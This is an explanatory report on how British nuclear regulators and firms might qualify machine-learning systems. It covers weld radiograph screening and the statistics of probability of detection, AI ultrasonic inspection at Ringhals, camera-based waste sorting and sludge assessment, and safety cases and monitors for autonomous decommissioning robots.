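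The two descriptions would also call for different evidence. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), a recommended practice from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification, distinguishes four roles for a model. The model can check a person's analysis independently, alert a person who is reading all the data, choose which data the person reads, or do the whole analysis alone. In the problem statement, the weld system chooses what a person reads. ENIQ says a model in that role takes over responsibility for the areas it does not flag, so qualification has to concentrate on detection. The summary describes a system close to full autonomy, for which the firm would also have to qualify how the models locate, characterise and size defects. ENIQ wrote the practice for plants in service but says its principles also apply to manufacturing.

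ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (2021) covers software that helps identify possible defects in digital radiographs, but the sandbox proposal would give software a larger role. The firms may also have to persuade people other than regulators, since the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT, 2026) says that automating such decisions also depends on insurers and on how case law develops.

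Defining the requirements includes deciding which part of the workflow must meet the target of a 90 per cent probability of detection for actionable defects. A defect is missed if either the sorting model clears the film or the grading model classes the defect as acceptable. If each model correctly flags 90 per cent of actionable defects and their errors are independent, the pair finds only 81 per cent. Each would need to reach about 95 per cent for the pair to reach 90. The firms could avoid this problem by setting the target for the whole chain and testing it as one system.

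### Ninety per cent detection at 95 per cent confidence

ONR describes the full target, 90 per cent detection at a 95 per cent confidence level, as the current industry standard. Human inspectors may do no better, as Operations Engineer reports that participants at an earlier sandbox in 2023 put the probability of detection for human inspection of plant structures at about 90 per cent.

The confidence level describes how hard the test is to pass by luck, and the reasoning is the same as for the cell camera, which needed 29 trials without a miss for each combination of conditions. If a model finds exactly 90 per cent of actionable defects, the chance that it finds all of *n* independent ones is 0.9ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, it should pass at most one time in 20:

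0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms turns the inequality round, because the logarithm of 0.9 is negative:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) = 28.4

So the model has to find all 29 defects. To allow one miss, the firm has to add the chance of missing exactly one defect, which is n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. The total first falls below 0.05 at 46 defects.

| Detection to be shown, at 95% confidence | Misses allowed | Defects needed |
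|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 29 |
| 90% | 1 | 46 |
| 90% | 2 | 61 |
| 90% | 3 | 76 |
| 99% | 0 | 299 |

The firm has to choose its row before the test. If it can extend a 29-defect test to 46 defects after one miss, a model that detects 90 per cent of defects has about a 7 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent.

Good models would also often fail the test. A model that finds 95 per cent of defects would get 29 out of 29 less than a quarter of the time, and one that finds 98 per cent would fail almost as often as it passed. A developer who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs a model that performs well above the target, or a larger test that allows some misses.

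Large pores are easier to see than small ones, so a single percentage can't show how well a model detects flaws of different sizes. Inspection engineers therefore plot the probability of detection against flaw size, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. They record each test flaw as a hit or a miss and fit the curve to the results. In one common version, the logarithm of the odds of detection rises linearly with the logarithm of the size. For example, if a hypothetical model found half of the pores 1 millimetre across and 90 per cent of those 2 millimetres across, it would be expected to find about 78 per cent at 1.5 millimetres and almost 99 per cent at 4 millimetres.

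If actionable pores start at 1.5 millimetres, this model misses more than one in five of the smallest ones that matter. It would still have about a 70 per cent chance of passing a test on 29 pores 4 millimetres across. Engineers therefore often quote the smallest size at which the lower confidence limit of the curve reaches 90 per cent, and compare it with the smallest flaw the plant's safety case requires them to find. Even a long lack-of-fusion flaw can be barely visible if the radiation crosses it at the wrong angle, so pores can't stand in for it in a test. A firm that wanted to meet the target separately for pores, wormholes and lack of fusion would need at least 29 of each, or 87 defects in all.

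### Whether the test images are good enough

Finding 87 real defects may be difficult, because nuclear manufacturers make few bad welds. If one weld in 50 had an actionable defect, a manufacturer would need films of about 4,350 welds to collect 87 defects, and would need more for training. ONR suggests that manufacturers decide at the start whether data from other applications or synthetic data would be appropriate.

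A laboratory can make flawed welds on purpose, or software can insert the image of a flaw into a film of a good weld. Either method can produce enough examples for the statistics, but the result applies only to defects like those in the test. If the software leaves a faint edge around each inserted pore, the model may learn to find the edge. A score of 29 out of 29 would then be weak evidence that the model can find real pores. ENIQ wants firms to disclose any simulated data and lets them use physical reasoning to justify it. A firm might compare synthetic pores with real ones of the same size. Training on synthetic defects and saving the real ones for the final test would be more convincing.

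ONR reports that the developers train and test the weld models on images of each type of defect, with no "normal" images in either set. Synthetic defects can't fill this gap. A model that marked every film as defective would find 29 defects out of 29 in such a test. To measure the false-alarm rate, someone has to run the model on films of good welds, which builders have in abundance, and count how many it flags. ENIQ expects the data to contain representative examples of both flaws and non-flaws. The omission may reflect an early stage of development, but as described, the test cannot show that the first model separates cleared films from defective ones.

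Scores can be misleading with normal data too. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, tested several models for the NRC on ultrasonic data, which come from sound waves instead of X-rays. They trained one model on a steel plate with saw cuts and tested it on a section of pipe with fatigue cracks. The model passed every sample, including all 128 that contained a crack, but its accuracy was still 73 per cent because the other 352 samples were defect-free.

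### What a sample review would catch

Suppose a builder makes 1,000 welds and takes one film of each. Twenty welds have an actionable defect. The AI finds 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980 films. The radiographer checks every flagged film, as in ONR's problem statement. The radiographer also re-reads a random sample of the cleared films and finds 90 per cent of any defects in that sample.

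The AI flags 67 films, of which 18 have defects and 49 are false alarms. It clears the other 933, two of which have defects.

| Share of cleared films re-read | Films re-read | Missed defects found, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 25% | 233 | 0.45 | 40% |
| 50% | 467 | 0.90 | 70% |
| 100% | 933 | 1.80 | 99% |

To review a 10 per cent sample, the radiographer has to read more films than the AI flags in total, and five times out of six the review finds neither of the two missed defects. It raises overall detection from 90 per cent to about 91. If a safety case counted this review as a layer of defence in depth, it would be claiming very little protection from that layer.

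Sampling might still be useful for checking that the system keeps meeting its requirements, but it is a weak check. Suppose the builder changes its welding method and the AI's detection rate falls to 50 per cent. The cleared films now contain ten missed defects, and a 10 per cent sample has roughly a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one. Even then, the builder cannot tell whether the AI has deteriorated, because a sample also finds a missed defect one time in six when the AI is working normally. Mixing films with known defects into the daily work would test detection much more directly.

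ENIQ recommends monitoring the false-alarm rate as an early warning that a model is being given unfamiliar data. It expects false alarms to increase before missed flaws become noticeable, because the model examines far more sound metal than flawed metal. In the example, doubling the false-alarm rate would raise false alarms from 49 to 98, which a supervisor would notice. But the builder needs to know the normal rate first, and can't get it from the weld models' test data. The early warning can also fail. When Elen and colleagues moved a model from plate to pipe, it missed every crack and raised no false alarms.

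The example is also relevant to ALARP. If a radiographer working alone finds 90 per cent of defects, they would miss two across all 1,000 films, about as many as the AI with a sample review. The proposal would then save time and find roughly the same number of defects. The builder could instead keep the radiographer reading every film and add the AI as a second reader. If the two made mistakes independently, together they would miss only 0.2 defects on average. The real gain would be smaller, because faint defects are hard for both. Still, a builder that chose to save the radiographer's time would need to explain why having both read every film was not reasonably practicable.

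### Trials on American weld data

Elen and colleagues also ran the closest published test of a commercial product. The product, from the Finnish company Trueflaw, is designed to find flaws in ultrasonic scans of dissimilar metal welds, which join two different metals, for example where a pipe meets a reactor nozzle. They ran it on laboratory welds with known flaws, most of them deliberately grown fatigue cracks, and an expert inspector checked each reported indication.

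The model found 92.5 per cent of the flaws and missed three, which implies 37 out of 40. This does not meet the British target, although the rate looks better, because a test with three misses would have needed 76 flaws. A model that detects only 90 per cent of flaws would do at least this well in about four out of ten such tests. Elen and colleagues put the lower bound on the model's detection rate at 81 per cent. More than half of the indications they counted were false.

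A newer version found every flaw, but Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* reports that it also had a higher false-call rate. If it was tested on the same 40 flaws, finding all of them would demonstrate a detection rate of at least about 93 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The extra false calls matter less if an inspector reviews each one, although inspectors who see many false calls may start to dismiss real flaws.

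The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit organisation, has been working with Trueflaw to develop AI for ultrasonic inspection. In October 2022, EPRI said its models for dissimilar metal welds were at an advanced stage of development. It had trained a model on practice samples with added virtual flaws, begun blind tests, and was looking for a plant to host a trial. Its work on reactor lids was further ahead. Dozens of tubes pass through the lid of a pressurised water reactor, and inspectors look for cracks in and around them.

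In early 2022, EPRI's analysts tried an AI model at an American plant while the usual contractor independently inspected the same 78 tubes. The model flagged about 2 per cent of the data, cutting what an analyst had to read from 7 kilometres of scans to 141 metres. The analysts reached the same results as the contractor. About 13 per cent of the flags had no identifiable cause in the tube.

That comparison with a full human reading is stronger evidence than a sample review would give, but it shows only that the AI flagged what the contractor found. A crack that both missed would have gone undetected. EPRI dealt with this partly by testing the model on samples with known flaws, using more than five times the data of a normal American qualification. The model flagged every flawed region, but it also flagged between 13 and 59 per cent of the data, which EPRI attributes to the samples containing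 far more flaws than a real lid.

EPRI had also retrained the model during the plant shutdown because a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes kept triggering flags. Retraining on three data files reduced the flagged share from 5 per cent to 2, and the team checked on a benchmark that detection had not suffered. This was a sensible improvement in a trial, but in a qualified inspection it would have invalidated the qualification, which covers one frozen version of the model.

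### Qualified use at Ringhals

The model for reactor lids is now in service in Sweden. ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* reports that the Ringhals plant used it in a qualified inspection on 3 June, after approval by the Swedish Qualification Centre. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) calls this the first AI application in a nuclear plant to require regulatory approval.

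ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) combines a technical justification with practical trials. At Ringhals the trials had an open part, on samples that inspectors could study beforehand, and a blind part. In the blind part, the Swedish body required the AI to flag every known flaw before any analyst could begin. The analysts then took their own test with the AI's help, and all passed. The AI's pass mark applied only to that set of flaws. Even a perfect score on 29 independent flaws would support a claim of only a 90 per cent detection rate.

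Analysts at the first inspection didn't trust the AI and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything, and at the next shutdown the plant relied on it from the start. The initial double reading was a good precaution, but its value as evidence depends on how many cracks the lids had. If the lids were sound, the agreement mostly showed that the AI could recognize sound metal as the analysts did.

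*Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (EPRI Journal, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the technology was qualified for Ringhals 3 and 4 and supported oversight of inspections at three American plants. Analysts still judge what it flags. EPRI said in 2025 that analysis with no human review would need substantial further evidence and changes to regulation. The version of the British proposal in which a radiographer only samples the decisions comes close to having no human review.

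EPRI is still working out how to requalify a system when its algorithm changes. This would be difficult for the British weld models because real defects are scarce. Once developers have used the test defects to improve a model, the firm has to find another 29 for the next independent test.

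## Sorting waste and measuring sludge at Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services

The sandbox that examined the weld models also examined two proposals for handling radioactive waste. They came from Sellafield Limited, which runs the site in Cumbria where Britain reprocessed spent nuclear fuel, and Nuclear Restoration Services (NRS), which is dismantling closed reactors. Both companies belong to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's oldest nuclear sites. The proposed systems both use a camera, one to judge how runny a sludge is and the other to pick certain items out of solid waste, but neither is in service.

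### Low-level and intermediate-level waste

Low-level waste (LLW) is mostly ordinary material with some contamination. *Computer Vision for Low-Level Nuclear Waste Sorting*, a review article, gives mop heads, paper towels and floor sweepings as examples. In Britain, LLW can have at most 4 gigabecquerels per tonne of alpha activity and 12 of beta and gamma activity (a gigabecquerel is a billion radioactive decays a second). Waste above either limit is intermediate-level (ILW), unless it gives off so much heat that engineers have to allow for it when designing the store. LLW can go to a repository near the surface, and some of the least radioactive can go to landfill. ILW stays in specially built stores, and most of it is due to go to a deep repository that Britain has not yet built.

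Misconsignment means sending waste down a route not permitted for it. If an ILW item goes out as LLW, workers at the disposal site may handle a container that is more radioactive than recorded. The item then sits in a repository whose safety case does not cover it, and recovering it means finding one container among thousands. A faulty instrument can cause misconsignment without any AI. In 2013 a court fined Sellafield Limited £700,000 after a wrongly configured monitor passed four bags of LLW as ordinary rubbish and they went to a landfill site.

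The opposite mistake, storing LLW as ILW, wastes money and space but rarely endangers anyone, so sites accept it deliberately. According to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *NDA launches pioneering robotics partnership to manage nuclear waste* (2025), they currently treat all mixed waste as ILW or plutonium-contaminated material because sorting it by hand is complex and hazardous. Better sorting would save money mainly by moving waste into the less protected category, where wrongly sorted waste does the most harm.

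### Judging sludge by how it falls

Sellafield's old silos and ponds contain large amounts of sludge, which has to go into skips (large metal boxes) for storage. Sellafield Ltd describes a machine at one silo that reaches down with a hydraulic grab and lifts the contents into a skip inside the machine. ONR does not say whether the AI tool is meant for this silo, or why the strength of the sludge affects how far to fill a skip. But stiff sludge would tend to pile up, while runny sludge would level out and might slop over the side when the skip moves. The question of how far to fill skips predates the AI proposal, and the University of Leeds has supported experiments to inform Sellafield's skip-filling strategies.

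The proposed tool films drops of sludge as they fall. Sludge with a high shear strength, meaning that it takes a large sideways force to make it flow, keeps its shape better than weak sludge. A neural network marks the drop in each video frame, and the software tracks how its outline changes. Established algorithms then analyse these changes. The tool gives the operator a number for how runny the sludge is and a recommended fill level for the skip.

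If the network only finds the outline, the tool is easier to test. Engineers can compare the network's outlines with hand-drawn ones, and separately check the calculation on materials of known strength. They would still have to test the two steps together, because a small error in the outline might produce a large error in the calculated strength.

The developers have no training data yet. They will probably create it by dropping materials with known flow properties on a test rig, which provides a correct answer for every drop, unlike film of real sludge. But real sludge may contain lumps, and radiation can add specks to the camera's images. In a different project, on judging distance from a single camera, the supplier Veolia found that a mixture of simulated and real images gave the best results and that software could remove radiation noise with little loss of performance, but Veolia Nuclear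 Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear* gives no figures for either finding. A convincing final test of the sludge tool would include real sludge whose strength someone had measured another way, and the person taking those measurements might receive a radiation dose.

#### Two drops in three

ONR gives a preliminary target: the AI should correctly characterise at least two out of every three drops, assessed in sets of three. Suppose that the model is right about each drop with probability *p*, and that its mistakes are independent. It can get exactly two right in three ways, so the chance of at least two is:

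3p²(1−p) + p³

If *p* is 0.8, this comes to 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896. Taking three drops therefore gives the right answer almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one drop.

The target still needs a second number for how often a set must meet it. A model that gets two drops in three right on average might appear to pass, but it would get at least two right in only 74 per cent of sets. To do so in 99 per cent of sets, it would have to get about 94 per cent of individual drops right.

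Since the tool produces a number, a "correct" reading must be one within some tolerance of the true value, but ONR does not give the tolerance. It also does not describe how the tool would combine the three readings. Reporting the middle one would work well, because if at least two readings are within the tolerance, the middle one must be too.

All of this assumes that the model's errors on each drop are independent, but it is likely to make the same mistakes on three drops of the same sludge, as with the cell camera's ten images of one person. In the extreme case, the model is right about all three drops or wrong about all three, so the result for the set is right 80 per cent of the time, no more often than for a single drop.

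A less extreme case is more likely, such as one where three quarters of the sludge resembles the materials on the rig and the rest does not.

| Sludge | Share of sets | Right about one drop | Right about at least two in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the rig materials | 75% | 95% | 99.3% |
| Unlike the rig materials | 25% | 35% | 28.2% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 81.5% |

The model is still right about 80 per cent of drops overall, but sets of three now add only 1.5 percentage points to its accuracy. On the unfamiliar sludge they lower accuracy, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more common. The three readings may also agree, which would wrongly reassure an operator. More drops would not help, but a different kind of measurement might, such as the force needed to push a probe into the sludge. Participants in ONR's 2023 sandbox similarly said that a system using several streams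 of data is less sensitive to small changes in any one of them.

Qualified staff would make the final decision on how far to fill each skip. They could stop early despite a bad reading if they can see the sludge rising, but will probably follow the reading if they have no other information. ONR warns that staff who come to rely on AI may lose skills and awareness, and considers this particularly important where people are supposed to keep the final decision. A target as low as two in three could be reasonable if the worst result of a bad reading is a half-empty skip, but would be much harder to defend if an overfilled skip could spill.

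### Picking out items and checking them for radiation

Operators currently sort waste by looking for specific items by eye, and gamma checks back up their inspection. ONR reports that this process achieves zero misconsignment errors. Under the proposal, a model would do the visual search, and a conventional gamma detector would verify the radioactivity of the items it identifies. The aim is to find the items faster while keeping misconsignment errors at zero. The model currently detects about 80 per cent of these items.

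ONR does not name the items. This example assumes they are debris from the fuel of Britain's early Magnox reactors, which is only one possibility. The debris can include small nickel-alloy springs that are far more radioactive than the magnesium-alloy pieces around them. Suppose a batch of 1,000 pieces contains 50 springs that count as ILW, and everything else is LLW. The model picks out 40 of the springs and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the other pieces. The gamma detector confirms the 40 springs and rejects the mistaken picks. The other ten springs never reach the detector, so if the site treats whatever is left as LLW, it misconsigns all ten, even if the detector is perfect.

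Checking only the selected items therefore removes false alarms but does not catch misses. The site has two layers of protection against sending a harmless piece to the wrong place, but only one against missing a spring.

The result changes completely if the site rearranges the same equipment. The table assumes that the detector misses one in 100 of the ILW items it scans, never classifies LLW as ILW, and that its classification is final.

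| Arrangement | Pieces the detector checks | ILW sent out as LLW, on average | LLW kept as ILW, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model picks out ILW, and the rest goes as LLW | 88 | 10.4 | 0 |
| The same, but the detector also checks the rest | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The model picks out LLW, and the rest stays as ILW | 763 | 0.03 | 190 |

In the last arrangement, the model recognises 80 per cent of the LLW and wrongly picks 5 per cent of the springs. Missing a piece of LLW costs only money, because the piece stays in the more protected category. The detector checks every piece before it leaves that category, which is when a check is most useful.

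ONR's summary does not say which arrangement the firms have in mind, including whether the model looks for ILW or LLW, where the unpicked items go, and whether full containers pass another detector before they leave the site. It also gives no false-alarm rate and does not explain whether the 80 per cent refers to items or to images. If a camera films each item from several angles, a model that recognises the item in 80 per cent of images could find more than 80 per cent of items. But an item buried under others may be hidden in every image, so the errors are shared, as they were for the sludge.

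The developers could also make the model less selective. If it picked out 98 per cent of the springs and also wrongly picked 30 per cent of everything else, the detector would have to check 334 pieces instead of 88, but on average only one spring would go unchecked. That is worthwhile if a gamma reading takes a few seconds. If the detector checked every piece, the model's classifications would no longer matter much to safety, although the camera may still be useful for showing a robot where each item is.

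Even a gamma check on every item can miss plutonium and strontium-90, which give off little penetrating gamma radiation. Sites often estimate their amounts from a "fingerprint", the mixture of radioactive substances expected in waste from a particular source, but the estimate can be wrong if an item came from somewhere else. Veolia Nuclear Solutions (2025) proposes combining a camera's identification of each item with gamma spectroscopy, which measures the gamma radiation it emits, and X-ray fluorescence, which shows what material it is made of. Sites could then still measure an item's radiation when the camera fails to recognise it.

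The manual record of zero errors is also weaker evidence than it looks, since ONR does not report how many items it covers. By the arithmetic used for the welds, operators would have to sort 299 ILW items without error to support a claim of 99 per cent detection. A misconsigned item also counts as an error only if somebody discovers it. Still, a model that misses one item in five compares poorly with a process that has no known errors, and the firms would have to compare the two under both ALARP and BAT. One point in the AI's favour is that manual characterisation can be repetitive, prone to human error and a source of radiation dose.

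### Starting with strict controls

ONR suggests that firms can learn how reliable such a system is from trials and early operation, if it can fail safely. During a sorting trial, operators would measure how often the model misses items and how often it picks the wrong ones. The results would help them decide which controls against misconsignment the system needs in normal use. When the AI's reliability is very uncertain, ONR considers it generally prudent to start with stricter controls. Operators may later reduce or remove some of them if they can show that these are unnecessarily burdensome.

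Counting the misses requires checking the pieces the model does not pick out. In the spring example, the site would run every piece past the gamma detector during the trial. A model that detects 80 per cent of springs has only about a 1 per cent chance of detecting all of the first 20, so a trial on roughly 400 pieces would reveal its misses. Showing that a better model detects 99 per cent would take 299 springs without a miss, or about 6,000 pieces. Until then, the strict checks protect the repository and provide the evidence needed to relax them.

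Once the site stops checking the unpicked pieces, it can no longer tell how many springs the model misses. Checking a small sample would reveal little, as with the weld films. Operators could instead add dummy springs to the waste, which would not have to be radioactive because the camera records only appearance.

The evidence also applies only to the kind of waste tested in the trial. A second vault may hold older debris, with corroded springs that look different. ONR says a firm moving an AI system to a new use must reassess the assurance case and set controls to match how far the new use relies on the AI. The firm may therefore have to bring back the strict checks, which is impossible if the designers left no room for a second detector. ONR advises firms to consider from the outset whether a facility can be adjusted later.

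Nuclear sites already relax controls when the hazard has fallen. At Calder Hall, the closed power station at Sellafield, staff have moved from the safety case for an operating station to simpler arrangements. *When a nuclear power station becomes a demolition site* (Nichol, 2026) explains that workers have removed the fuel and that the remaining nuclear risk is small compared with the ordinary hazards of demolition. A sorting trial does not make the waste any less radioactive, so the case for lighter controls there depends entirely on measurements of the model and the checks around it.

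### Trials and claimed savings

The most advanced British project on sorting is Auto-SAS, which the NDA announced in June 2025. The NDA committed up to £9.5 million over four years to a robotic system at Oldbury, a closed power station in South Gloucestershire. AtkinsRéalis and Createc, two engineering firms working as ARCTEC, are building it to separate LLW from ILW retrieved from the site's vaults. The system will use several sensors to categorise the waste, then robotic arms will pick up each item and send it down the appropriate route. ONR does not say whether the sorting model in the sandbox is part of this project.

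Auto-SAS is not yet sorting radioactive waste. The first phase runs until August 2027 and is meant to deliver a fully working system in an environment without radioactive material. The second phase is a demonstration on real waste at Oldbury. Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste* describes Auto-SAS as one of two trials already taking place at the site, alongside a trial of remote-controlled arms. However, Tomorrow's World Today's *Robots Will be Deployed to Help Clean Decommissioned Nuclear Plants* reports that testing of Auto-SAS will begin around mid-2027.

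Suppliers have published few results from their demonstrations. Veolia and the software company Faculty AI built a demonstrator that sorts LLW from ILW using object detection, material classification and decision rules. The developers trained it on a limited number of real objects and on simulated data. They also gave it simulated radiation readings, because they could not easily test with radioactive material in a laboratory. Veolia reports that the system performed well even on items that were new to it, but gives no detection rate. Veolia says 80 or 90 per cent accuracy might be acceptable for other waste but is not enough for nuclear waste. The sandbox model's detection rate is at the bottom of that range.

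Another supplier, Innovative Physics, advertises a system that recognises and sorts debris by size, material and shape. *From Waste Chaos to Compliance* (Tanimola, 2025) presents it as able to work with any robot. Size, material and shape don't show how radioactive an object is, so a site would still need a radiation measurement to separate LLW from ILW. Sellafield uses other automation. Sellafield Ltd's *Sellafield Technology Radar* mentions a robotic arm in old glove boxes and a facility that has dismantled skips automatically, but neither is an example of AI sorting waste.

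The organisations that want the technology claim it could save large sums. ONR cites Sellafield Ltd's research review for 2024/25 (2025) for a potential saving of £100 million to £500 million from the sludge work. The NDA told a seminar in March 2026 that the sorting technology could save more than £400 million in storage and disposal costs. ONR adds that this assumes the NDA's sites develop the technology and apply it to a wide range of mixed waste. That saving is less than half a per cent of the cost of the whole clean-up, which the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Research, Development and Innovation at the NDA Group 2025* (2025) puts at over £100 billion, but it is more than forty times the Auto-SAS budget.

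Neither figure can come from a working system, because the sludge tool has no training data and Auto-SAS has not yet handled radioactive waste. Cautious controls may still affect the sorting estimate less than the hoped-for gain in speed, because the NDA expects to save on storage and disposal by moving waste out of the ILW category. A site that kept a gamma check on every item could still move the waste, though it would sort more slowly.

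## Robots in nuclear decommissioning

A robot moves as soon as its software issues a command, so an error can cause a collision or puncture a sealed enclosure before anyone notices. When a model only assesses waste from camera images, a mistake does no harm until somebody acts on the result. The robot's safety case has to cover whatever the robot might do in response to a wrong output.

### Remote control and autonomy

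Human operators drive most robots on nuclear sites, watching through cameras and moving the arm or vehicle with a controller, as they did with robots inside the JET fusion machine. An autonomous robot selects and carries out at least some of its actions without direct human control. A robot that repeats a programmed path is automated but makes no such choices, so engineers can check the whole path in advance.

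Oldbury has both the trial of remote-controlled arms and Auto-SAS, which is meant to sort waste by itself but has not yet handled radioactive material.

SecurityBrief UK reports that driving a six-axis arm can require specialist training and sustained concentration, which limits the number of people who can do the job. The Robotics and AI Collaboration (RAICo) has developed software with TOIA, a simulation and control company, to help operators. UKAEA's *RAICo* lists the collaboration's members as the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the NDA, Sellafield Ltd, the University of Manchester and AWE Nuclear Security Technologies. The software estimates what the operator intends and adjusts the commands, for example by stopping the arm before it gets too close to a wall. The operator still drives, but a safety case would have to consider what happens if the software misjudges the operator's intention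 and blocks a necessary movement.

Full autonomy is much harder to justify. Adelard think it unlikely that anyone could list every sequence of actions a fully autonomous robot could take, let alone work out which are safe. They recommend that researchers first develop assurance methods for systems with limited control, such as over a single actuator. Until those methods improve, they expect full autonomy only where a failure has no safety significance or where physical barriers make every possible action harmless.

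### A safety case for a robot on a fuel pond

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) sets out what a safety case for an autonomous robot might look like, with comments from ONR and Sellafield Ltd. The hypothetical robot surveys a pond where spent fuel lies under more than 10 metres of water, and it navigates with the help of a machine learning model that classifies images.

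The case follows the CAE layout. Its top claim is that the robot is adequately safe for its task, and six supporting claims cover the following:

- the team compared the options and can justify its choice
- it identified and analysed the hazards
- it derived safety requirements from them
- the design complies with those requirements
- the operator uses the robot within a safety management system
- the work follows relevant standards and good practice.

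Several parts of the case contain placeholders, because a hypothetical robot has no test records or design documents. Anderson and Dennis also assume that the comparison of options has already favoured an autonomous robot. This claim might be the hardest to support on a real site, since a remotely operated boat could survey the same pond.

The robot could splash contaminated water with its propellers, ignite hydrogen at the surface or break down where nobody can retrieve it. Anderson and Dennis analyse only one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents. They put the resulting dose below 2 millisieverts (mSv), which is less than the average person in Britain receives from all sources in a year, and say a real licensee would use its own figure. They consider the same protective measures suitable for doses up to 20 mSv. A robot that could cause a much larger dose would need more reliable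 protection than either of the two methods they describe.

**Method 1** is a mechanical guard. Flexible whiskers surround the robot, and when one touches something it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers. The guard does not depend on the robot's software, and it is simple enough that engineers can estimate its reliability. It cannot steer the robot away from an obstacle. The robot coasts after losing power, so the whiskers have to reach further than it coasts.

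The navigation still has to work reasonably well. If the guard fails once in 100 demands and the robot heads for a wall ten times a year, the operator can expect one collision in ten years. If poor navigation makes the robot head for a wall 1,000 times a year, that rises to ten collisions a year. Anderson and Dennis add that frequent demands would wear out the components and encourage operators to ignore or disable the guard.

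**Method 2** lets the robot steer around the obstacle. An ultrasonic or laser sensor, running conventional software, looks for obstacles independently of the image classifier. If either reports one, a separate controller chooses what to do. The controller repeatedly reads the sensors, applies written rules to select an action, and carries it out. Because people wrote the rules, a program can check every situation the rules distinguish to confirm that none leads to a forbidden action.

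| Part of the robot | Safety role in Method 1 | Safety role in Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier and navigation | Must not trigger the guard too often | May add a warning, but the case makes no claim for it |
| Whiskers and relay | Prevent the collision | Could serve as a fallback |
| Ultrasonic or laser sensor | None | Detects the obstacle |
| Rule-based controller | None | Chooses how to avoid it |
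| Conventional motion control | None | Carries out the manoeuvre |

In Method 2, the classifier can make the robot avoid an obstacle that the other sensor missed, but it cannot cancel that sensor's warning. If the sensor misses one obstacle in 100 and the classifier misses one in ten, the pair might miss one in 1,000. The claim in the safety case would still be one in 100, because Anderson and Dennis do not consider it feasible to make a claim for the machine learning. The extra chance of detection comes with extra false alarms, since either device can raise one.

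Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that firms could use Method 1 now. They expect Method 2 to become feasible in the medium term, once better tools exist. The verification software was an academic product that relied on Java, which engineers would not normally choose for a safety-critical controller that must respond within a fixed time. They knew of no tool that could check the timing of such a program directly, so a separate timer would have to stop the robot if it took too long to react.

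The later work has followed the second route but has not produced a robot in service. In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies met researchers to discuss inspection robots, including a small wheeled vehicle for photographing a room that contains radioactive material. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes the vehicle's design as an ordinary control system monitored by a separate, formally verified safety agent that corrects violations. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, then modelled a similar robot patrolling a nuclear store. The patrol is also an illustrative scenario, and they plan to add components that learn.

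### What a monitor senses and what it can override

The whiskers and the safety agent are both monitors. Adelard's report for ONR describes a general architecture for monitors and distinguishes three kinds, shown here with examples for an inspection robot.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Inputs and surroundings are within the range the designers planned for | Light level in the store | Simple limits may not capture what makes an image usable |
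| Health | The AI shows no internal signs of trouble | The navigation model's confidence in its position | The AI itself often produces the confidence value |
| Behaviour | Outputs and actions stay within safe bounds | Speed and distance from obstacles | Tight bounds can prevent useful work |

Adelard warn against treating a model's confidence value as a probability or using it to calculate reliability. They also advise against relying heavily on monitors that try to recognise unfamiliar data. These monitors also depend on the training data, so a gap in the data can affect both the model and its monitor. A light meter avoids this problem because it does not use training data, but it can only measure light.

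The designers decide what a monitor may override. The monitor might limit a command to a maximum value, block it, stop the robot or sound an alarm. Adelard expect that control will usually pass to a person after the monitor intervenes, because there will probably be no conventional system to take over.

Adelard distinguish two regions to decide when the monitor should intervene: a safe region, in which the system causes no harm, and an effective region, in which its supplier has shown that it works. Normal operation should stay within both. A robot that drifts out of its normal conditions can be left to recover without help while it remains in both regions, but the monitor should intervene if the robot is at risk of leaving either.

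### A speed and distance limit

Suppose that a robot inspects drums in a store. A machine learning model chooses its route, and a conventional monitor measures its speed and its distance from the nearest object. The monitor and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the robot then slows by 1 metre per second every second, and the designers add 0.2 metres for measurement error. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the distance in metres that the robot needs is:

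0.3v + v²/2 + 0.2

| Speed (metres per second) | Distance needed (metres) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

The simplest rule would be to stop whenever anything comes within 1 metre. This is safe at every speed up to the robot's maximum of 1 metre per second, but it would prevent the robot from inspecting a narrow aisle. A robot 0.6 metres wide in a 1.6-metre aisle never has more than 0.5 metres of clearance on both sides at once, so it would stop at the entrance.

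A better monitor applies the formula continuously and limits the robot's speed to suit the distance. The robot can then travel down the middle of the aisle at about 0.5 metres per second and approach within 0.4 metres of a drum at 0.4 metres per second. Both rules leave enough room to stop, but only this one lets the robot do its job. Adelard describe the same trade-off more generally, saying that tighter limits on an AI system's behaviour make it easier to monitor but remove some of the reason for using AI.

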